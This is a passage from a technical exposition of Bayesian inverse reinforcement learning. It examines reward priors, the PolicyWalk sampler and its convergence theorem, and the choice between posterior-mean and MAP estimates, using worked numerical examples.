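Laplacian: P(r) = 1/(2σ) × exp(−|r|/(2σ))

The Laplacian has a sharper peak at zero and longer tails than the Gaussian. If both have the same standard deviation, a reward lies within a tenth of a standard deviation of zero with probability 13% under the Laplacian and 8% under the Gaussian. The probability that it lies more than three standard deviations away is 1.4% under the Laplacian and 0.3% under the Gaussian. The Laplacian therefore better describes a task with a few rewarding states, although in such a task most rewards would be near zero, not just 13%. In the two-state example with a total reward of 2, the Gaussian with σ = 1 makes (1, 1) more probable than (0, 2) by a factor of e, so it favours spreading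 reward out, while the Laplacian gives both the same density. Choi and Kim recommend either prior when the observer expects rewards near specific values, which need not be zero.

Planning tasks have a few goal states with high rewards, while the other states have low or negative ones. Here the suggestion was a Beta distribution with both parameters equal to 1/2:

P(r) = 1 / [(r/Rmax)^(1/2) × (1 − r/Rmax)^(1/2)]

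This density is lowest in the middle and rises steeply towards 0 and Rmax. It only partly fits the description. It is symmetric, so a state is as likely to be a goal as not. About 20% of states fall in the lowest tenth of the range and another 20% in the highest tenth. A Beta distribution with parameters 0.1 and 0.9, which has a mean of 0.1 Rmax, would make goals rare. The formula also excludes negative rewards unless the observer shifts the range.

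Two of these densities, as printed, do not integrate to 1. The Laplacian integrates to 2, so its constant should be 1/(4σ), and the Beta density integrates to πRmax. These errors do not affect a sampler's results, because constant factors cancel from its acceptance ratio. The constants would matter when comparing different families of priors by how well they predict the behaviour, or when inferring Rmax from the data.

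The Beta prior also causes a more practical problem because its density is infinite at exactly 0 and Rmax. A sampler moving on a grid that includes those values could step onto one and never accept a move away, so the grid has to exclude them.

### Why a flat prior over all rewards fails

Ramachandran and Amir suggested that an observer who does not want to choose Rmax could try P(R) = 1 for every vector of real numbers. This prior is improper, which means that its integral is infinite and it is not a probability distribution. Statisticians often use improper priors because the likelihood can fall off fast enough for the posterior to have a finite integral, but the softmax likelihood does not fall off fast enough.

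To see why, describe a reward function by the reward c of one chosen state and the differences D between the other states' rewards and c. Changing c while keeping D fixed adds a constant to every reward, which leaves the softmax likelihood unchanged. The likelihood is therefore a function L(D) of the differences alone, and the normalising constant is

Pr(O) = ∫ ∫ L(D) dc dD

For every D, the inner integral is infinite because it integrates a positive constant over the whole real line. More observations change L(D), but it remains positive and independent of c, so the posterior does not exist for any demonstration.

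Fixing one reward removes c, but the posterior may still not exist. In the two-state example with a = 0, if the agent has always chosen B, the likelihood approaches 1 as b grows, so its integral over b is still infinite. If the agent has chosen B nine times and A once, the likelihood falls towards zero as b goes to plus or minus infinity. With β = 1 its integral is 0.12, so the posterior exists.

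A sampler would not reveal the problem, since every ratio it computes is finite. In the two-state example, b − a could stabilise while the average of a and b fluctuated at random forever. The estimated mean of each reward would then depend on when the analyst stopped the program. The unnormalised likelihood that Ramachandran and Amir printed makes this worse because it rises with the level of the rewards, so the sampled rewards would keep increasing without limit.

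With a softmax likelihood, any prior that integrates to one gives a posterior that can be normalized, because the likelihood never exceeds 1 and its average over the prior is therefore finite.

### One observed move under two priors

Suppose the observer knows that a = 0 and β = 1, and sees the agent move from A to B once. The likelihood is 1/(1 + exp(−0.9b)). The prior for b could be uniform on [−2, 2] or Laplacian with σ = 1/2, whose correctly normalized density is ½ exp(−|b|). The mean of |b| is 1 under both priors.

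Both priors are symmetric about zero. Since moving is as probable under a reward b as staying is under −b, the average likelihood is exactly 1/2, and the posterior is twice the prior times the likelihood:

Uniform: ½ / (1 + exp(−0.9b)) for −2 ≤ b ≤ 2

Laplacian: exp(−|b|) / (1 + exp(−0.9b))

| After one move | Uniform prior | Laplacian prior |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that b > 0 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
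| Posterior mean of b | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| Most probable b (MAP) | 2 | 0 |

The two priors give similar probabilities and means, but their most probable (MAP) values differ greatly. Under the uniform prior, the posterior density rises with the likelihood up to the bound, so the MAP value is whatever Rmax the observer chose. Under the Laplacian prior, the log-prior falls by 1 for each unit that b rises above zero. One observed move raises the log-likelihood by at most 0.45 per unit, so the posterior still peaks at zero.

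After two moves the posterior still peaks at zero, after three it peaks at 0.59, and after ten it peaks at 2.31. The Laplacian prior therefore keeps the MAP reward at exactly zero until there is enough evidence against it. But a sample from the posterior is almost never exactly zero, and the posterior mean shifts after the first observation.

### Where the data have no influence

The argument against the flat prior has a counterpart for proper ones. If the likelihood depends only on the differences D, Bayes' rule gives

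Pr(c | D, O) = P(c | D)

Once the differences are known, the distribution of the overall level is the same after the demonstration as before it.

For example, suppose a and b have independent Gaussian priors with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the observer watches a β = 1 agent long enough to be certain that b − a = 0.94. The average of a and b still has its prior distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.71. The posterior for b has mean 0.47 and the same standard deviation, so there is still a 25% probability that b is negative, and further observation of this agent in this MDP will not lower it.

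Under other priors, the data can affect the level indirectly. With a uniform prior on [−1, 1], learning that b − a = 1.5 restricts a to between −1 and −0.5, and so the average of a and b to between −0.25 and 0.25. But this information comes from the bounds the observer imposed.

Demonstrations can also fail to determine the rewards of individual states. Michini (2013), in *Bayesian Nonparametric Reward Learning from Demonstration*, observed that reward estimates for states far from any demonstration tend to "wander" during sampling. Changing such a reward hardly affects the likelihood, so the sampler accepts almost any proposal that the prior permits. In Michini's test, the demonstrations began in one room of a five-room grid and gave little information about some of the other rooms.

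Demonstrations can also leave combinations of rewards undetermined, which is less obvious than failing to determine an added constant or the reward of a distant state. Bajgar and colleagues tested their sampler on a nine-state grid where the task ends at a goal with a reward of 10. The posterior for the goal's reward included mildly negative values, but only in combination with negative rewards elsewhere. An agent that heads for the goal may be seeking a positive reward there or escaping negative rewards in the other states. The probability of each explanation depends partly on the prior, which in this test was an independent Gaussian for each state's reward.

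### Ng and Russell's algorithm as a MAP estimate

Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) presented its linear program's preference for wide gaps between actions as a natural heuristic. Ramachandran and Amir stated a theorem that would give this preference a probabilistic meaning, namely that the algorithm returns the MAP reward under a Laplacian prior when the expert's policy is optimal and fully known. They left out the proof for lack of space.

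Half of the correspondence is easy to see. The logarithm of the Laplacian prior is, up to a constant,

log P(R) = −(1/(2σ)) Σ_s |R(s)|

This is Ng and Russell's penalty on large rewards. Dividing the log posterior by β gives the penalty a coefficient of λ = 1/(2σβ). The λ that Ng and Russell leave adjustable therefore measures how small the observer expects rewards to be, relative to how much the observer trusts the expert. Their bound |R(s)| ≤ Rmax corresponds to truncating the prior.

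The rest of the objective has to come from the likelihood. The match is exact if the likelihood is zero for every reward under which the observed policy is not optimal, and otherwise proportional to

exp(β Σ_s [Q^π(s, π(s)) − the highest Q^π(s, a) among the other actions])

Taking the logarithm and dividing by β then gives Ng and Russell's objective term by term, and requiring the likelihood to be positive gives their constraints. Choi and Kim later used similar scores, exp(β f(O; R)), to express several older algorithms as MAP estimates. For Ng and Russell's algorithm for sampled trajectories, they used a uniform prior and set f to the expert's estimated value minus the optimal value.

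But Ramachandran and Amir gave a different likelihood, and with theirs the equivalence fails in the two-state example. Suppose the observer sees the full policy once, moving in A and staying in B, and β = σ = 1, so λ = 0.5. Ng and Russell's program returns (−Rmax, Rmax). The unnormalised formula again favours the constant reward (Rmax, Rmax), as it did under a uniform prior. The normalised softmax gives b − a = 1.06, with a anywhere between −1.06 and 0, if Rmax is large enough to allow these values.

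The softmax does resemble Ng and Russell's objective when β is small. For k actions, its logarithm is then approximately

log Pr(a | s, R) ≈ −log k + (β/k) Σ_a′ [Q*(s, a) − Q*(s, a′)]

which rewards wide gaps to all the other actions, as in the variant that Parr's lecture slides present. A small β describes an expert who acts almost at random, however, whereas the theorem assumes an optimal one. When β is large, the softmax gives nearly full probability to the observed policy as soon as the gaps are clearly positive, and widening them further gains almost nothing. The Laplacian then shrinks the reward. In the example, the MAP value of b − a falls to 0.07 at β = 100 and approaches zero as β grows, so it tends towards the degenerate reward that Ng and Russell wanted to avoid.

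The theorem is best read as explaining the penalty term. The preference for wide gaps is a separate choice that doesn't follow from the Laplacian prior or from the assumption that the expert is optimal.

### Linking the rewards of neighbouring states

Independent priors ignore any similarity between states. Ramachandran and Amir illustrated an alternative with adventure games, in which an agent explores a dungeon, collects treasure and avoids guards and traps. Each state has m binary features, including where the agent is, whether it has a key and whether a door is locked. Two states are neighbours if they differ in a single feature. Neighbours often have similar rewards. For example, once the agent has picked up the treasure, it no longer matters whether the door is locked.

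To express this, they borrowed the Ising model, which physicists use to describe magnets whose atoms tend to align with their neighbours:

P(R) = (1/Z) exp(−J Σ_(s,s′) R(s)R(s′) − H Σ_s R(s))

The first sum runs over pairs of neighbouring states. The coupling J controls how strongly the rewards of neighbouring states affect each other, and H raises or lowers all rewards together. With the minus signs as printed, neighbouring states tend to have similar rewards only if J is negative. Unlike the softmax denominators, Z does not depend on R, so a sampler can ignore it.

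In the two-state example with J = −1 and H = 0, the prior is proportional to exp(ab). For rewards between −1 and 1, the pair (1, 1) is 7.4 times as probable as (−1, 1). The most probable rewards are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), which are constant and explain no behaviour, so the demonstration has to outweigh their higher prior probability. The rewards must also be bounded, because otherwise exp(ab) grows without limit as a and b rise together, and the prior is improper. The physical model avoids this problem because each atom takes only the values −1 and 1.

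Ramachandran and Amir tested the Ising prior on generated dungeon games, whose objects came from a knowledge base of common-sense facts. They varied the number of states from 10 to 1,000 and compared the Ising prior with uniform and Gaussian priors by measuring the distance between the inferred and true rewards. In their plot, this distance was clearly smaller with the Ising prior.

This result supports using knowledge about a task in the prior, but it is unclear how much it depends on tuning, because "Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning" does not report J and H or explain how they were chosen. The comparison also measured only the error in the rewards. Some differences between rewards have no effect on behaviour, so a prior that resembles how the games were constructed can reduce this error without predicting the agent's actions any better. Computing an apprentice policy from each estimate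 would have shown whether the improvement mattered for acting.

### Priors in later work

Michini, in a thesis supervised by Jonathan How, gave each state's reward a prior with a high peak at zero and two lower peaks, with 0.4 times its weight, at the minimum and maximum reward. Under this prior, a state's reward is probably zero and otherwise probably extreme. It suits the same planning tasks as the Beta prior but makes goals less common than ordinary states and allows for hazards. Michini pointed out that such a prior reduces the ambiguity of IRL by limiting which rewards are plausible.

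The test environment was a grid of 225 squares with a block of positive rewards, a block of negative ones and zeros everywhere else, which is the pattern the prior describes. The prior's peaks also make sampling harder, because a random walk that changes one reward at a time has to cross the dips between them. With three per state, the prior alone has 3²²⁵ peaks, or about 10¹⁰⁷.

Another approach restricts the form of the reward. Trinh, Chen and Brown (2024), in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, wrote it as a weighted sum of k features of the state and required the weights to have length one:

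R(s) = w · φ(s), with ‖w‖₂ = 1

In one test, a grid of 25 squares had four types of square. Squares of the same type shared a reward, so the observer had to infer four weights instead of 25 rewards, and demonstrations were informative about squares the expert never visited. The possible weights form the surface of a sphere, which has a finite area, so even a flat prior over them is proper.

Fixing the length removes the arbitrary scale of the reward, which does not affect an optimal policy, but it may not remove the arbitrary level. In the two-state example with one weight per state, (0, 1) and (−1, 0) both have length one and give the same b − a. Fixing the length also limits b − a to at most √2, so at β = 1 the agent moves out of A at most 78% of the time. An observer who sees it move on 95% of visits must use a larger β, or treat β as unknown and give it a prior too.

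Tests since 2024 have often used Gaussian priors. Bajgar and colleagues used a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 10 for every state of their nine-state grid. One square was an obstacle with a reward of −30, three standard deviations below the mean. The prior probability of a reward of −30 or lower was about 1 in 740. The posterior can still reach such values when the behaviour supports them, whereas a uniform prior with Rmax = 20 would have ruled them out.

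*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* used N(−1, 3) as the prior on each state's reward in 100 random grids of 64 squares, where the mean of −1 represents a penalty for each step. It drew the true rewards from the same distribution. If the prior and the likelihood both match the process that generates the data, exact Bayesian inference is well calibrated on average, so its 90% intervals contain the truth 90% of the time. This makes the test a good check on a sampler or an approximation, but it cannot show what happens when the prior is wrong. The match was not quite complete, because the tenth of states with the highest rewards also ended the episode. An observer who knew which states were terminal could have expected higher rewards there than the prior implied.

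In their main experiments, Ramachandran and Amir generated rewards from a Gaussian distribution but inferred them with a uniform prior. The choice of prior can make a large difference. Choi and Kim recovered rewards much more accurately with the true Gaussian prior than with a uniform one.

For environments with too many states to list, *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* used a Gaussian process, a prior over functions under which the rewards of any finite set of states have a joint normal distribution. In a simulated moon landing and a driving task, the covariance between two state-action pairs x and x′ was

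k(x, x′) = σ₀² exp(−½ Σ_d ((z_d − z′_d)/ℓ_d)²)

where z and z′ are their standardised features and ℓ_d sets how quickly similarity fades along feature d. As in the Ising prior, similar states have similar rewards, but this prior is proper without any bound on them.

The Gaussian process has more settings to choose. The standard deviation σ₀ started at 50 for the moon landing and 1 for driving, roughly matching the size of the true rewards in each. An observer of a real expert might not know that size. The starting values of ℓ_d came from the expert's trajectories, and training then adjusted both ℓ_d and σ₀ to fit the data. The demonstrations thus influenced the prior as well as the likelihood, so the prior was no longer strictly a distribution held before seeing any behaviour.

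## 2007: PolicyWalk and the claim of fast convergence

Ramachandran and Amir estimated the posterior mean by MCMC, which would ordinarily require solving the MDP from scratch for every proposed reward. Their algorithm, PolicyWalk, avoids most of that work by storing the optimal policy for the current reward and reusing it for the next one.

### The algorithm line by line

PolicyWalk modifies an older sampler called the grid walk, which *Zeroth-order Logconcave Sampling* (2025) traces to early algorithms for drawing random points from a convex body. The grid consists of all points whose coordinates are multiples of a step size δ. Vempala's *Geometric Random Walks* (2005) defines two grid points as neighbours if they differ by δ in one coordinate. A reward function on N states therefore has up to 2N neighbours, each of which raises or lowers one state's reward by δ.

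PolicyWalk runs as follows:

1. Pick a grid point R at random.
2. Compute an optimal policy π for R by policy iteration.
3. Pick one of the neighbours of R at random and call it R′.
4. Evaluate the stored policy under the new reward, by computing Q^π(s, a) for every state and action with R′ in place of R.
5. Look for a state where some action has a higher Q^π than the policy's own action. If there is none, π is still optimal and Q^π equals Q*.
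6. If there is one, run policy iteration on R′, starting from π, to get a new optimal policy π′ and its Q-values.
7. Divide the posterior density at R′ by the density at R. Move to R′ with a probability equal to this ratio, capped at 1, and store π′ if step 6 produced one. Otherwise keep both R and π.
8. Return to step 3.

Policy iteration computes the values of the current policy, switches each state to the action that is best under those values, and repeats until no switch improves the policy. Starting from the old policy saves time because a change of δ in one reward usually alters the optimal policy in only a few states, if any.

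Step 4 takes little computation because the value of a fixed policy is linear in the reward, V^π = (I − γT^π)⁻¹R. Changing one reward by δ adds δ times one column of the inverse matrix to V^π. If the program has also stored the products of this matrix with each action's transition matrix, it can update each Q-value with one multiplication and one addition. For 1,000 states and four actions, that is about 4,000 multiplications, whereas solving the linear system again would take some 300 million. The program has to update the stored matrices whenever the policy changes, so it saves the most computation when neighbouring rewards mostly share an optimal policy.

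Given the same random numbers, PolicyWalk visits the same rewards as a grid walk that solves every MDP from scratch. Each step takes less computation, but PolicyWalk needs just as many steps.

### One step in the two-state example

With a fixed at 0, the walk moves only in b. In this example, δ = 0.1, β = 5 and the prior is uniform. The observer has seen the agent move from A to B once. The walk is at b = 0.2, and its stored policy is to leave A and stay in B. The walk then proposes b = 0.1.

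Under the stored policy, V^π(A) = 9b and V^π(B) = 10b, so the values fall from 1.8 and 2 to 0.9 and 1. The Q-values at the proposed reward are:

| State | Stay | Move |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| B | 1.00 | 0.91 |

The stored policy still picks the better action in both states, so the sampler skips policy iteration. The gap in state A is 0.09, which gives the observed move a probability of 1/(1 + exp(−5 × 0.09)) = 0.611. At b = 0.2, the gap was 0.18 and the probability was 0.711, so the walk accepts the proposal with probability 0.611/0.711 = 0.86.

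Ramachandran and Amir's printed formula omits the softmax denominators and would give a very different ratio. The Q-value of the observed move falls from 1.8 to 0.9, so the ratio would be exp(−4.5), or about 0.01.

Suppose the walk later reaches b = 0 and proposes b = −0.1. Under the stored policy, staying in A is now worth −0.81 and moving −0.9, so the policy fails the test in step 5. One round of policy iteration changes the action in both states, and the new policy stays in A and moves out of B. The probability of the observed move falls from 0.5 to 0.39, and the walk accepts the proposal with probability 0.78. If it rejects the proposal, the computation spent on policy iteration is wasted.

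### Choosing the step size

A small δ keeps the walk within the region of one policy for longer, so most steps take little computation, but the walk moves slowly. A random walk needs about m² steps of size δ to travel a distance of mδ. With 100 states, the sampler selects each state's reward once every 100 steps on average. At δ = 0.1, a reward would take about 10,000 steps to drift by 1, even if the sampler accepted every proposal. At δ = 0.01, it would take about a million. A large δ moves the walk faster, but the sampler rejects more proposals and runs policy iteration more often.

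### The convergence theorem

Ramachandran and Amir did not leave the number of steps to trial and error. Their introduction announces that under a uniform prior the chain mixes rapidly and reaches the correct answer in polynomial time. The theorem behind this adds a condition on the size of the rewards. If the prior is uniform between −Rmax and Rmax for each state, and Rmax = O(1/N), then PolicyWalk samples from the posterior to within an error ε in

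O(N² log(1/ε)) steps.

O(N²) means at most some constant times N² once N is large, and the theorem does not give the constant. Doubling the number of states would multiply the bound by four, which would be very good for a method that searches an N-dimensional space.

The proof relies on a result from Applegate and Kannan's *Sampling and Integration of Near Log-Concave functions* (1991). A positive function F is log-concave if its logarithm f is concave, so it has no separate peaks where a walk could get stuck. As *Random Walks in a Convex Body and an Improved Volume Algorithm* explains, Applegate and Kannan were computing volumes. They replaced a body's sharp boundary with a smooth function, so they had to sample from log-concave densities as well as uniform ones. They also allowed functions that are only nearly log-concave.

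Two properties of f enter their bound. Its steepness is the most that f can change per unit of distance, where the distance between two reward functions is the largest difference in any one state's reward. Its slack measures the departure from concavity. Draw a straight line between the values of f at two rewards. The slack is the furthest that f can dip below any such line, and it is zero if F is log-concave. In the form Ramachandran and Amir quote, the number of steps is

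O(N² × Rmax² × steepness² × exp(2 × slack) × log(1/ε)).

It remains to bound the two properties for the posterior. Under a uniform prior, Ramachandran and Amir take f(R) = β Σ Q*(s_i, a_i), and the argument goes like this:

1. Choose any policy π and define f_π(R) = β Σ Q^π(s_i, a_i). This function is linear in R, and it never exceeds f, because no policy does better than the optimal one.
2. Every Q-value lies between −Rmax/(1 − γ) and Rmax/(1 − γ). With N terms in the sum, f_π is therefore never more than 2βN·Rmax/(1 − γ) below f.
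3. Take a reward on the line between R₁ and R₂. There f is at least f_π, and f_π is the weighted average of its values at R₁ and R₂. Those values are at most 2βN·Rmax/(1 − γ) below f, so this amount bounds the slack.
4. If Rmax = O(1/N), the N in the slack cancels and the slack stays constant as the problem grows. The steepness is O(N).

Multiplying the factors gives N² × (1/N²) × N² × a constant, which is O(N²).

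The printed derivation of the steepness has a gap, because it divides the largest possible change in f by the width of the cube of rewards, but two rewards can be much closer together than that. The conclusion still holds, because changing each reward by at most h changes each Q-value by at most h/(1 − γ), which limits the steepness to at most βN/(1 − γ).

The proof also doesn't need the policy π. A function whose highest and lowest values differ by r never falls more than r below a line segment joining two points on its graph. Here r is 2βN·Rmax/(1 − γ), which is exactly the slack in step 3. The proof therefore uses only the fact that Q-values in an MDP are bounded, and it applies to any posterior whose density varies by at most a constant factor over the whole cube.

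### How large the constant is

With β = 1, γ = 0.9 and Rmax = 1/N, the slack is 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20, and the factor exp(2 × 20) is about 2 × 10¹⁷. The other factors come to 100N², or 10,000 for a problem with ten states. Without log(1/ε) and the unstated constant in Applegate and Kannan's bound, the total is about 2 × 10²¹ steps, which would take around 75 million years at a million steps per second.

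The bound grows quickly as the discount factor approaches 1. At γ = 0.99 the slack is 200, and the exponential factor has 174 digits.

This upper bound is often far too pessimistic. With the softmax likelihood and a uniform prior, the posterior in the two-state example is log-concave, so its true slack is zero and the exponential factor is 1. In the fork-and-hall problem, with normal priors on the two rooms' rewards x and y, the posterior has two peaks, but the density between them falls only to 94% of its peak height. If the agent enters the hall a hundred times instead of once, the peaks move out to about (0.85, 0) and (0, 0.85), and the most probable reward with x = y is about (0.77, 0.77). All three rewards make entering the hall more than 99% likely, so even a hundred entries hardly distinguish them. The density at (0.77, 0.77) is still 72% of its peak height, so the dip would hardly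 slow a random walk between the peaks.

But the exponential cannot simply be dropped for every nearly log-concave function. Vempala explains slow mixing by bottlenecks, which he measures with conductance. The conductance φ is the lowest chance, over all regions holding at most half of the probability, that a walk inside the region leaves at the next step. A walk needs about 1/φ steps to leave the worst region, and a number of steps proportional to 1/φ² is enough to mix. If two peaks have a dip between them where f is lower by h, the walk is at the bottom of the dip exp(h) times less often than at the peaks, and φ can be smaller by the same factor. The 1/φ² bound can then grow by a factor of exp(2h), which has the same form as the factor in the theorem.

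*Escaping the Local Minima via Simulated Annealing* (Belloni, Liang and colleagues, 2015) studied a different sampler, hit-and-run, which jumps along random lines and can cover long distances in one step. Its bound for nearly log-concave functions also contains an exponential factor, exp(6 × slack). At a slack of 20 this factor is about 10⁵², so the bound gives Bayesian IRL no better guarantee.

The bound Ramachandran and Amir quote also omits some conditions, though these do less damage:

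- The grid must be fine enough. Frieze and Kannan (1999), in *Log-Sobolev Inequalities and Sampling from Log-Concave Distributions*, who analysed the same walk, suggest a δ of about one over the steepness. With the numbers above, that is 1/(10N), or some 20 grid values per reward.
- The starting point matters. *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization* (2014) derives a step count from Applegate and Kannan's conductance that includes the logarithm of one over the smallest probability of any grid point. With 20 values per reward there are 20ᴺ grid points, so this would add a factor of about N. PolicyWalk can avoid it by starting at a uniformly random reward, because under the theorem's condition the posterior is never more than a factor of exp(20) from uniform.
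- The standard proofs assume a lazy walk, which stays where it is half of the time whatever the proposal. PolicyWalk as printed does not do this, but adding it would only double the number of steps.

### Whether the rewards can be rescaled

The theorem applies only to rewards of order 1/N, which few problems have. Ramachandran and Amir write that this "is not really a restriction" because one can sample small rewards, compute their mean, and multiply it by a constant. This leaves the optimal policy unchanged and scales all the Q-values by the same factor.

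That is true of the mean once it has been computed, but shrinking the rewards also changes the posterior that the sampler explores. The likelihood depends on β times the reward, so dividing every reward by 1,000 at fixed β has the same effect as keeping the rewards and dividing β by 1,000. The model then describes an expert who chooses almost at random.

For example, in an MDP with 1,000 states, two actions, γ = 0.9, β = 1 and Rmax = 1/1,000, the Q-values of the two actions can differ by at most 2γRmax/(1 − γ) = 0.018. The agent therefore chooses its better action at most 50.45% of the time under any reward function the prior allows. An observer would need to see about 12,000 choices in one state for the difference from 50% to equal one standard error.

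No permitted reward makes this model fit an expert who picks the same action nine times out of ten. The mean reward might still point in the right direction, which is all that matters for choosing a policy. But the spread of the samples would mostly reflect the prior, and multiplying the samples by 1,000 would not turn them into samples from the intended posterior.

Raising β as the rewards shrink would leave the likelihood unchanged, but the slack contains the product β·Rmax, so it would not shrink either. In a ten-state problem with β = 1 and Rmax = 1, the slack is 200. The condition on Rmax therefore limits how strongly the behaviour can favour one reward over another.

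### The missing denominators and the number of observations

The proof takes f to be β Σ Q*, which leaves out the reward-dependent denominators of the softmax. This omission causes much of the slack of 20. For example, f is 10 at the constant reward Rmax and −10 at the constant reward −Rmax, although both rewards explain any behaviour equally well.

The theorem still holds for the softmax likelihood, with the denominators put back. With two actions, the log-probability of one observation varies by at most β times the largest gap between Q-values. Over N observations, the total variation is at most 2βγN·Rmax/(1 − γ), which is 18 with the same numbers as before, so the slack is at most 18. With more actions, this limit can be up to twice as high. The steepness is still O(N), and the bound is still O(N²) steps, with a constant that is just as impractical.

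The other problem is that N stands for two different things. In the factor N² it is the number of states, but in the slack it is the number of terms in Σ Q*(s_i, a_i), which has one term per observation. The proof thus assumes as many observations as states. With n observations, the slack is 2βn·Rmax/(1 − γ). Ten observations in a ten-state problem with Rmax = 0.1 give the slack of 20 calculated above, but a hundred observations give 200. The correct condition is that Rmax shrink like 1/n, or like 1/N if that is smaller. This keeps the total evidence bounded as the observer collects more behaviour.

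The guarantee is strongest when the demonstration contains little information about the reward, which is the opposite of what an observer would like. If the demonstration strongly favours some rewards, the theorem gives no useful limit on the running time, and users must check in each application whether the chain has converged.

### Chain lengths in practice

Later users of the method have chosen the chain length themselves. Brown and Niekum ran 10,000 steps in their grid worlds, with a step size of 0.01. They discarded the first 100 steps and kept every twentieth step after that, which left 495 samples. Each step of their walk changed two feature weights and kept the sum of the weights' absolute values at one. They also deleted repeated state-action pairs from the demonstrations because they had found that the likelihood was sensitive to pairs that occur much more often than others. Removing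 the repeats limits the amount of evidence, and therefore the slack, but discards information about how consistently the expert chose.

Bajgar and colleagues collected a million samples from the original PolicyWalk because successive samples were strongly correlated. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis had remarked in 2011 that initialisation mattered most, which would be surprising if the chain had run long enough for its starting point to stop affecting the samples.

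PolicyWalk was still in use in 2025, though without its grid. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combined it with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which uses the gradient of the log posterior to propose distant but probable rewards. The paper's samplers ran for 100 warm-up steps, then 200 to 1,000 more depending on the environment, and kept every other sample. They restarted whenever new demonstrations arrived.

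### The 2007 experiments

Ramachandran and Amir tested PolicyWalk on random MDPs with 10 to 1,000 states and Gaussian rewards. One of their two imperfect experts used Q-learning, which estimates Q* by trial and error, and stopped short of the optimal policy. The other planned over slightly fewer steps than the horizon time.

PolicyWalk sampled from the posterior under a uniform prior, and Ng and Russell's algorithm received the same trajectories. The comparison used two measures:

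- Reward loss is the Euclidean distance between the inferred and the true reward vectors.
- Policy loss takes the policy that is optimal for the inferred reward and adds up, over all states, how much value it loses under the true reward.

Ramachandran and Amir report a substantial improvement on both measures, with each kind of expert.

The reward loss is the weaker evidence, because cautious estimates score well on it even if they explain nothing. Suppose the true rewards have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An estimate of zero for every state has a typical error of 1 per state, although it predicts no behaviour. An estimate that gets the sign of every reward right but sets each one to 3 or −3 has a typical error of 2.3. Ng and Russell's linear program tends to push rewards to their limits, as it did in the two-state example, while a posterior mean under a uniform prior stays near zero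 for states whose rewards the data barely constrain. PolicyWalk could therefore have a lower reward loss without having learned more about the expert.

Policy loss does not have this flaw, since multiplying all rewards by a positive constant or adding a constant to them leaves the optimal policy unchanged. The improvement in policy loss suggests that a model that allows for mistakes helps when the expert makes them. It is less clear how much of the gain requires a posterior distribution, because the experiment did not include a single best-fitting reward under the same likelihood. It also did not include a learner that copied the expert's actions. The learner acted in the same MDP as the expert, so the experiment did not test whether rewards carry over when the environment changes, which was the main advantage Ramachandran and Amir claimed for them over copied policies. They listed a change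 in the transition probabilities among their open questions.

Good policy losses are not evidence that the sampler used the right posterior. It could have achieved them with the formula without denominators, even though that formula gives the highest density to a constant reward. In the two-state example, suppose the observer sees the agent move out of A once and stay in B once, with β = 1 and rewards between −1 and 1. The density of the unnormalised posterior is highest at (1, 1), which does not explain the agent's actions, but its mean is about (0.47, 0.85). The mean correctly ranks B above A because the observed actions lead to B, and the formula most strongly raises the rewards of the states that follow observed actions. Both rewards are too high, since the data contain no information about their level, but the policy computed from the mean is correct.

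Ramachandran and Amir also compared the posterior itself with a reference distribution, for an MDP with 16 states. They generated rewards and kept those that led the expert to produce the same trajectory. In principle, this check could expose a bad likelihood as well as a badly mixed chain, because the retained rewards reflect how the simulated expert actually chose. They plotted the rewards of two arbitrarily chosen states from each distribution side by side and judged the distributions very close.

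However, the comparison was only visual and covered two of the sixteen rewards for one trajectory. If the trajectory contained little information about those two rewards, both plots would mainly show the prior and would agree whatever likelihood was used. The check is also limited to small problems. With two actions, 16 states have 2¹⁶ = 65,536 deterministic policies, so if a trajectory fixes the action in every state, on average only about one generated reward in 65,536 will reproduce it. With 1,000 states, a match is too unlikely for the check to be feasible.

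## 2011: posterior mean or most probable reward

PolicyWalk returns thousands of reward functions, but a learner needs one policy to act on, and a researcher studying what an expert values usually wants one reward function. Ramachandran and Amir averaged the samples. In 2011 Choi and Kim argued that this average can contradict the behaviour it was inferred from, and that the most probable reward under the posterior (the MAP reward) is a better choice.

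### What each estimate minimises

The best single summary of a distribution depends on what errors cost. Suppose the cost is the squared distance between the estimate R̂ and the true reward R. Its expected value under the posterior splits into two parts,

E‖R − R̂‖² = E‖R − R̄‖² + ‖R̄ − R̂‖²

where R̄ is the posterior mean. The first part is the same for every estimate, and the second is zero only when R̂ = R̄, so the mean is best. If the cost is the sum of the absolute errors instead, the best estimate is the median of each state's reward.

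The usual argument for the MAP reward uses a loss of 0 if the estimate is within a small distance of the truth and 1 otherwise. The best estimate is then the centre of the ball of that radius that contains the most posterior probability, and shrinking the ball should bring its centre to the posterior's peak. *Maximum a Posteriori Estimators as a Limit of Bayes Estimators* (2016) shows that this limit can fail, although several textbooks state it as a general fact. Even where it holds, the loss is the same for every estimate outside the ball, however large the error.

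In the two-state example, suppose that a = 0, b is uniform between −1 and 1, β = 5, and the agent moves from A to B once. The posterior density of b is 1/(1 + exp(−4.5b)), which increases with b up to the upper bound of 1. The probability that b is positive is 0.85.

| Estimate | Value of b | Expected squared error | Expected absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.42 | 0.153 | 0.321 |
| Median | 0.48 | 0.156 | 0.318 |
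| MAP | 1 | 0.484 | 0.575 |

The MAP value is worse on both measures than ignoring the observation and guessing 0, which has an expected squared error of 0.333 and an expected absolute error of 0.5. The choice of estimate doesn't affect the policy here, because all three estimates are positive and so lead to moving out of A and staying in B.

### Why the mean reward gives the best policy on average

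Ramachandran and Amir also proved that the optimal policy for the posterior-mean reward has the lowest expected policy loss, so the learner can solve one MDP instead of searching over policies for the whole posterior.

The proof relies on the linearity of value in the reward. For a fixed policy π, V^π = (I − γT^π)⁻¹R. Row s of the inverse matrix, written w(s, π), lists the expected discounted number of visits to each state for an agent that starts in s, so V^π(s, R) = w(s, π) · R. Then:

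1. Averaging over the posterior gives E[V^π(s, R)] = w(s, π) · E[R], because w does not depend on the reward.
2. The right-hand side is the value of π in an MDP whose reward is the posterior mean. The optimal policy for that MDP maximises it in every state at once.
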